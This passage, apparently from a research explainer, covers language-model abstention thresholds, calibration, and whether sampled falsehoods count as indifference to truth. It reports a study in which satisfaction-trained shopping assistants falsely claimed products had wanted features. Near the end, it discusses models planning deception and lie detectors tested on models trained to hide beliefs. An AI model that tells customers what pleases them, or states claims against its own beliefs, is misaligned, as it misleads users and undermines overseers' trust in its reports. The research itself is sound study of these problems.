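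The threshold is also less reliable with few draws. With 11 draws, a share above 0.75 means at least nine agree. A claim with probability 0.7 passes this test 31% of the time, and one with probability 0.8 fails it 38% of the time.

### What current models withhold

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, deducts a point for each error and nothing for abstaining, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$. Two of its leading models reach similar scores in different ways:

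| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Score at t = 0 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

(Only the scores at 0.5, Claude's accuracy and Gemini's rate of wrong answers among its non-correct ones are published figures. The rest follows from them, give or take rounding.)

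Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini makes far fewer errors. Claude would score higher at any threshold below about 0.35, and Gemini at any threshold above it. Both are well ahead of models from a year earlier. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong. The current version of the benchmark has dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

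Models tend to abstain more often on questions they would otherwise get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared reasoning models' abstentions with their earlier answers to the same questions and found this pattern in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Following a stated threshold is harder. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, with no stated threshold, began to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be the best policy if each error lost 0.63 points. When the researchers gave it explicit thresholds, its abstention rate changed in the right direction, but its decisions depended too little on its confidence.

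Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried several instructions with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, whose questions often concern little-known entities. One prompt announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, asked for a confidence level, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The last two columns score the outcomes by Kalai and colleagues' rule. All figures are per 100 questions:

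| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the question | 45 | 52 | 3 | −6 | −110 |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 36 | 20 | 44 | 16 | −24 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 16 | 3 |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty prevented most errors but also removed half of the right answers. The elaborate prompt kept more of those. For GPT-5 mini, though, discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better. With the same number of answers given, 32% were wrong, compared with 36% for the elaborate prompt.

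The announced payoffs did not work as a confidence threshold for answering. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above 0.7. Raising the penalty to 100 points raises that threshold to 0.994, but in a version without the principles, about 42% of the model's answers were wrong under both penalties. When abstaining earned 40 points, more than any answer could, the model still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

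A separate filter can enforce the threshold from outside. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the threshold only in the prompt, the model gave 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds. A filter based on P(True), recalibrated on 500 labelled questions, cut this to 16 right and 5 wrong. A selector trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong allowed about as many errors but let through 26 right answers. (The marking required an exact match, so some of the "wrong" answers were right.)

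The selector did not generalize well to other questions. At a threshold of 0.65 on Natural Questions, it answered 15% of the questions and got 46% of those wrong, a lower score than it would have earned by never answering.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained the model itself to follow a threshold given in the prompt. They explain why an earlier attempt had failed. A common training method rescales the rewards for several responses to the same question by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If half the responses earn 1 point and half lose 9, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, the same as if an error lost only 1 point. The division removes the size of the penalty, which the model needs to learn how cautious to be.

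He and colleagues left out the division and scaled the rewards down at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%, below the 90% requested.

On SimpleQA Verified, the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, could answer only about 8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A model that got every answer wrong would fall short by 45 points.

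## Whether sampled falsehoods show indifference to truth

In 1986 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech made without regard for whether it is true, unlike a lie, whose teller keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who credits a town's charm to its people without knowing or caring whether that is right. The remark could be true and still be bullshit, which "need not be false", as Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

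That blog post shares its title with a 2024 paper in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the idea to chatbots. They call an utterance bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her aims, and soft bullshit if not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and their argument applies to its true answers as well as its false ones.

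### The argument step by step

The brackets show what each premise is about.

1. Training adjusts a model to predict text, and truth is no part of that goal. (Training goal)
2. The model's probabilities therefore reflect which words are likely to come next, true or not. (Distribution)
3. The decoder picks each token from these probabilities alone, usually at random. (Random draw)
4. Nothing checks the resulting claim for truth before the user sees it. (Deployed system)
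5. Whatever makes claims in this way is indifferent to their truth. (Meaning of "indifferent")
6. So the claims are bullshit.

In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) combines premises 2 and 3 to conclude that a model that names the capital of Canada does not care about giving the right answer, even if its answer is right.

The argument doesn't depend on randomness. A greedily decoded model has the same training goal and the same probabilities, and its output is no more checked for truth. If a sampled "Seattle" is bullshit on these grounds, so is a greedily decoded "Seattle", and so is a greedily decoded "Olympia", the correct answer. Randomness isn't enough to show indifference to truth either, since a program that draws sentences at random from a list of verified facts never states a falsehood.

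An operator's choice to sample can still be evidence of their priorities. Suppose that, on each of many questions, a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Greedy decoding is right 70% of the time, and pure sampling is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A speaker who was 70% sure and only wanted to be right would always give the more probable answer. Sampling loses 12 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for variety. An operator who accepts that loss on factual questions has put something else ahead of accuracy, but this has no bearing on what the model was trained to do.

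### Tracking the facts

One reply to premise 2 is that a good predictor of mostly true text has to track facts. Fisher accepts that "Paris" is the most likely continuation of "The capital of France is" because the training data are consistent on this point, but sees such truths as by-products. By contrast, Levinstein and Herrmann conclude in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that the training goal alone does not show that a model lacks beliefs, because tracking the truth may be useful for prediction.

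One test of indifference to truth is whether the answer would have changed if the facts had been different. If Washington had moved its capital to Spokane a century ago, the training text would name Spokane and the model very probably would too. When asked for a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, the model fails this test, because it would give the same dates whichever day the person was born. The training goal and the decoder are the same in both cases, but the answer depends on the facts only in the first, so they are not enough to make a system indifferent to truth.

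Landes suggests that we can recognize bullshit in practice by whether we can infer the truth from it. If a friend who always exaggerates his insomnia claims three hours of sleep, we can infer that he slept more than three, but we learn nothing if he just picked a number that sounds low. By this standard, many of a model's answers are not bullshit. Base models that answer directly are nearly always well calibrated, so a claim that appears in 90% of their sampled answers is probably true, whereas an invented birthday is no evidence of the real date.

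Another reply is that probes find signals of truth inside models. These signals are weak evidence against indifference, because a speaker who has the relevant information and ignores it looks more indifferent than one who lacks it. When Gemma 2 attributed the Volvo bus to BMW, the information a probe could use evidently didn't determine the answer. Supporting the reply requires cases in which a signal affects what the model writes, such as models abstaining more often on questions they would get wrong.

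Defenders of the charge of indifference can answer that tracking truth as a means to another goal is different from aiming at it. A skilled bullshitter gets many things right because obvious errors are unconvincing. The difference shows when the real goal favors a falsehood, as when a base model repeats a common mistake about a state's capital even though its training data also included the state constitution. This answer seems right for base models.

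Such training doesn't rule out a system that aims at truth. Evolution presumably favoured accurate memory in humans because it helped them survive and reproduce, yet few people conclude that humans are indifferent to truth. How a capacity arose doesn't settle what it now does when truth and the original goal conflict. What a chatbot does in such a conflict depends heavily on post-training.

### What post-training rewards

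Premise 1 describes base models. In the talk *Output first*, Wyatt presents an objection that Gunkel and Coghlan published in 2025. They argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Some training schemes go further and deduct points for a false answer but not for an abstention.

Hicks and colleagues' own reasoning can support this objection. To argue that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, they suggest that a process like artificial selection gives a program something like an intention, in this case to pass as a normal conversation partner. If so, selecting models for correct answers should give them something like an intention to answer correctly. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also uses theories of function to examine the question, and argues that the charge has implausible implications.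 One of those theories, Larry Wright's from 1973, holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. On that theory, if a company keeps a model in service because its answers are right, giving right answers is one of the model's functions, whatever its first stage of training rewarded.

But post-training can also reward pleasing people. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a language model as a "politeness engine", which reproduces the surface of sincerity without being constrained by truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what training for user satisfaction does to small Llama models that act as shopping assistants. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature the customer wanted, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. For Llama 3 8B, the assistant claimed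 that the product had the feature this often:

| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The statistical association between the information the model was given and what it claimed, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues found that the model had become less committed to reporting that information, more than it had become confused about the products. Random sampling can't explain this, because the claims all moved towards the answer that customers like. Most of the false claims therefore probably came from the learned distribution.

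The experiment shows how far training for satisfaction can push a model away from the truth. It is weaker evidence about current chatbots, whose developers also reward correct answers.

Liang and colleagues also propose a Bullshit Index, which compares a model's claims with its own probabilities:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. The probability is measured with a multiple-choice question. An index near 1 means that the model's claims hardly depend on these probabilities. Honest mistakes score low because the claims follow mistaken probabilities. Systematic lying also scores low, but with a negative $r$.

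Sampling can raise the index with no change in the model. Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. If it calls a statement true exactly when the probability is above one half, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it draws each verdict at random with those probabilities, $r$ falls to 0.4 and the index rises to 0.6. This increase reflects noise from the decoder, not indifference to truth. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, sampling raises the index only to 0.1, so the problem mainly affects questions on which the model is unsure.

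### Definitions that do without a mind

If language models have no minds, it's unclear whether they can be indifferent to anything, or even say anything. Fisher compares them to wind in the trees, which does not tell anyone to be quiet when it makes a "shhh" sound. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" in a way that doesn't require mental states. A system does it when it answers a factual question with a claim it has not assessed for truth.

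The argument then depends on premise 4. A system that looks a claim up is not bullshitting, even if its source is poor and the claim turns out false. Changing the temperature makes no difference, because it involves no assessment of the claim. Withholding answers with a low P(True) does seem to count as an assessment. Majority voting is a borderline case, because it compares the model's answers only with one another and lets through a false answer that the model gives consistently.

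An example from Fisher shows why one answer is not enough to diagnose a system. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one. In November it replied that there was no record of the incident. She thought ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers, although she notes that other users still got false accounts. Two draws from an unchanged distribution could also explain the difference. A model that invents the story half the time and denies it otherwise would give these two answers, in this order, in a quarter of such trials.

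Wyatt judges the output instead of the process. On this account, a claim offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. A list of five non-existent articles is bullshit, but a referee's report that finds real flaws in a draft is not, even if the same model wrote both. This avoids the odd result that all of a model's correct answers are bullshit. But an expert's honest mistake can also fail to further an inquiry, so the definition loses much of Frankfurt's contrast between carelessness and error.

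On Wyatt's account, a system is bullshitting while it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not, so the verdict can depend on the decoder. If we assume that a wrong city never helps the person asking, the first invented Washington model is bullshitting at temperature 2, where it is wrong 62% of the time, but not at temperature 0.5, where the figure is 32%. The second model, which ranks Seattle first, is bullshitting at both temperatures and under greedy decoding.

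### Who makes the claim

Anyone who says that sampled falsehoods show indifference to truth has to say what is indifferent, and there are several candidates. The distribution is a poor one. It gives probability to both "Olympia" and "Seattle" as the capital of Washington State, so if giving an answer probability counted as asserting it, the distribution would contradict itself.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". They separate the simulator, which is the base model together with sampling and a user interface, from the characters it simulates, which exist only in the text it generates.

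On this view, a probability of 0.3 for Seattle could describe a mixture of plausible speakers, 70% of whom know the capital and 30% of whom are sincerely mistaken, rather than one speaker who is unsure. Sampling a word then also selects a speaker. This fits the way GPT-4 defended its false opening claim about 9,677 but rejected its own factor in a separate conversation. The first character had committed itself to the claim, on this view, and the new conversation brought in a new character. The view fits a post-trained model less well, because post-training favours a single assistant character that presents itself as well informed.

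When someone relies on the answer, the deployed system is the best candidate for indifference to truth. It includes the probabilities, the draw and any checks, and an operator is responsible for how they work together. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the operator could have prevented the 12-point loss. An operator may have good reasons to sample, such as avoiding endless repetition, so a random draw alone does not prove carelessness. Ignoring a known, easy way to prevent false answers would be better evidence.

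### Probabilities and degrees of belief

Whether a sampled falsehood goes against what a model believes depends on whether the model has beliefs and on how we measure their strength, which philosophers call credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common ways to measure credence: asking a model how confident it is in a claim, counting how often it makes the claim over many draws, and reading off P(True).

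*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) sets out the objection that a model's probabilities are not probabilities of propositions and do not correspond to strength of belief. Counting how often sampled answers make a claim, in any wording, addresses the first part of the objection by estimating one probability for each proposition. It doesn't address the second part. For example, if a user asks for a story in which a tourist gets the capital of Washington wrong, the probability of "Seattle" goes up, but that is no reason to think the model's belief about the capital has changed.

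The three measures can also disagree. For example, claim probability and P(True) can differ widely. P(True) can also exceed 0.5 for both Olympia and Seattle, which no coherent set of credences allows.

Some evidence suggests that language models have credences. Credences normally help explain behaviour, and whether some models abstain depends on their confidence. Good calibration is also consistent with having credences, but a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street conclude that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current measurements may be unreliable even if they do.

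Sampling also makes it harder to interpret a model's probabilities as credences. An agent who wanted to answer correctly and had a credence of 0.7 that Olympia is the capital of Washington would always say "Olympia", but sampling from the same probabilities can produce "Seattle" three times in ten. It seems safer to treat claim probability as a measure of what the system tends to write, and to look for separate evidence, such as consistency across different prompts, before calling it a belief.

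### Lies and slips

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods, from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. We can check truthfulness without knowing whether a model has beliefs. To test honesty, we can assume for the sake of argument that a model believes whichever claim it assigns the highest probability.

| Most probable claim | Claim drawn | True? | Matches the supposed belief? |
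| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympia, 0.7 | Olympia | Yes | Yes |
| Olympia, 0.7 | Seattle | No | No |
| Seattle, 0.6 | Seattle | No | Yes |
| Seattle, 0.6 | Olympia | Yes | No |
| None, 365 equal dates | A wrong date | No | No belief to match |

The second row is a sampling-induced error. The answer conflicts with the supposed belief, but a lie also requires an intention to deceive. The falsity of "Seattle" played no part in the draw, and the same procedure produces "Olympia" 70% of the time. In the fourth row, the same kind of accident produces a true answer. Greedy decoding removes both mismatches, so on this supposition it makes the model always honest about the capital, even if the model's belief is false and every answer is therefore wrong.

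"Slip" is closer, because a slip also departs from what the speaker would normally say. However, a person who makes a slip meant to say something else and will usually correct it on noticing, whereas a model may have had no plan to say "Olympia" and may go on to produce arguments for "Seattle". The word works best as an analogy for the deployed system, whose operator wanted the right answer and whose decoder selected a wrong one. The third row is more like an honest mistake. The invented birthday fits "bullshit" best, because the system states a date as fact without any basis, and does so under every decoder that has to give a date.

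Some sampling-induced errors could be lies. A random draw early in a model's reasoning could lead it to plan a deception. If that happened in 30% of draws and the other 70% led to true answers, each false answer would count as sampling-induced, but it would not be a slip. An investigator would have to compare the reasoning behind the true and false answers.

Lie detectors for language models are not yet reliable. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. When models were simply prompted to lie, all four detectors had worked better on the more capable ones. On the specially trained models, the detectors that used internal activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This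 was partly because Cooney had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the reasoning, so the judge may do worse on models whose reasoning does not reveal their beliefs.
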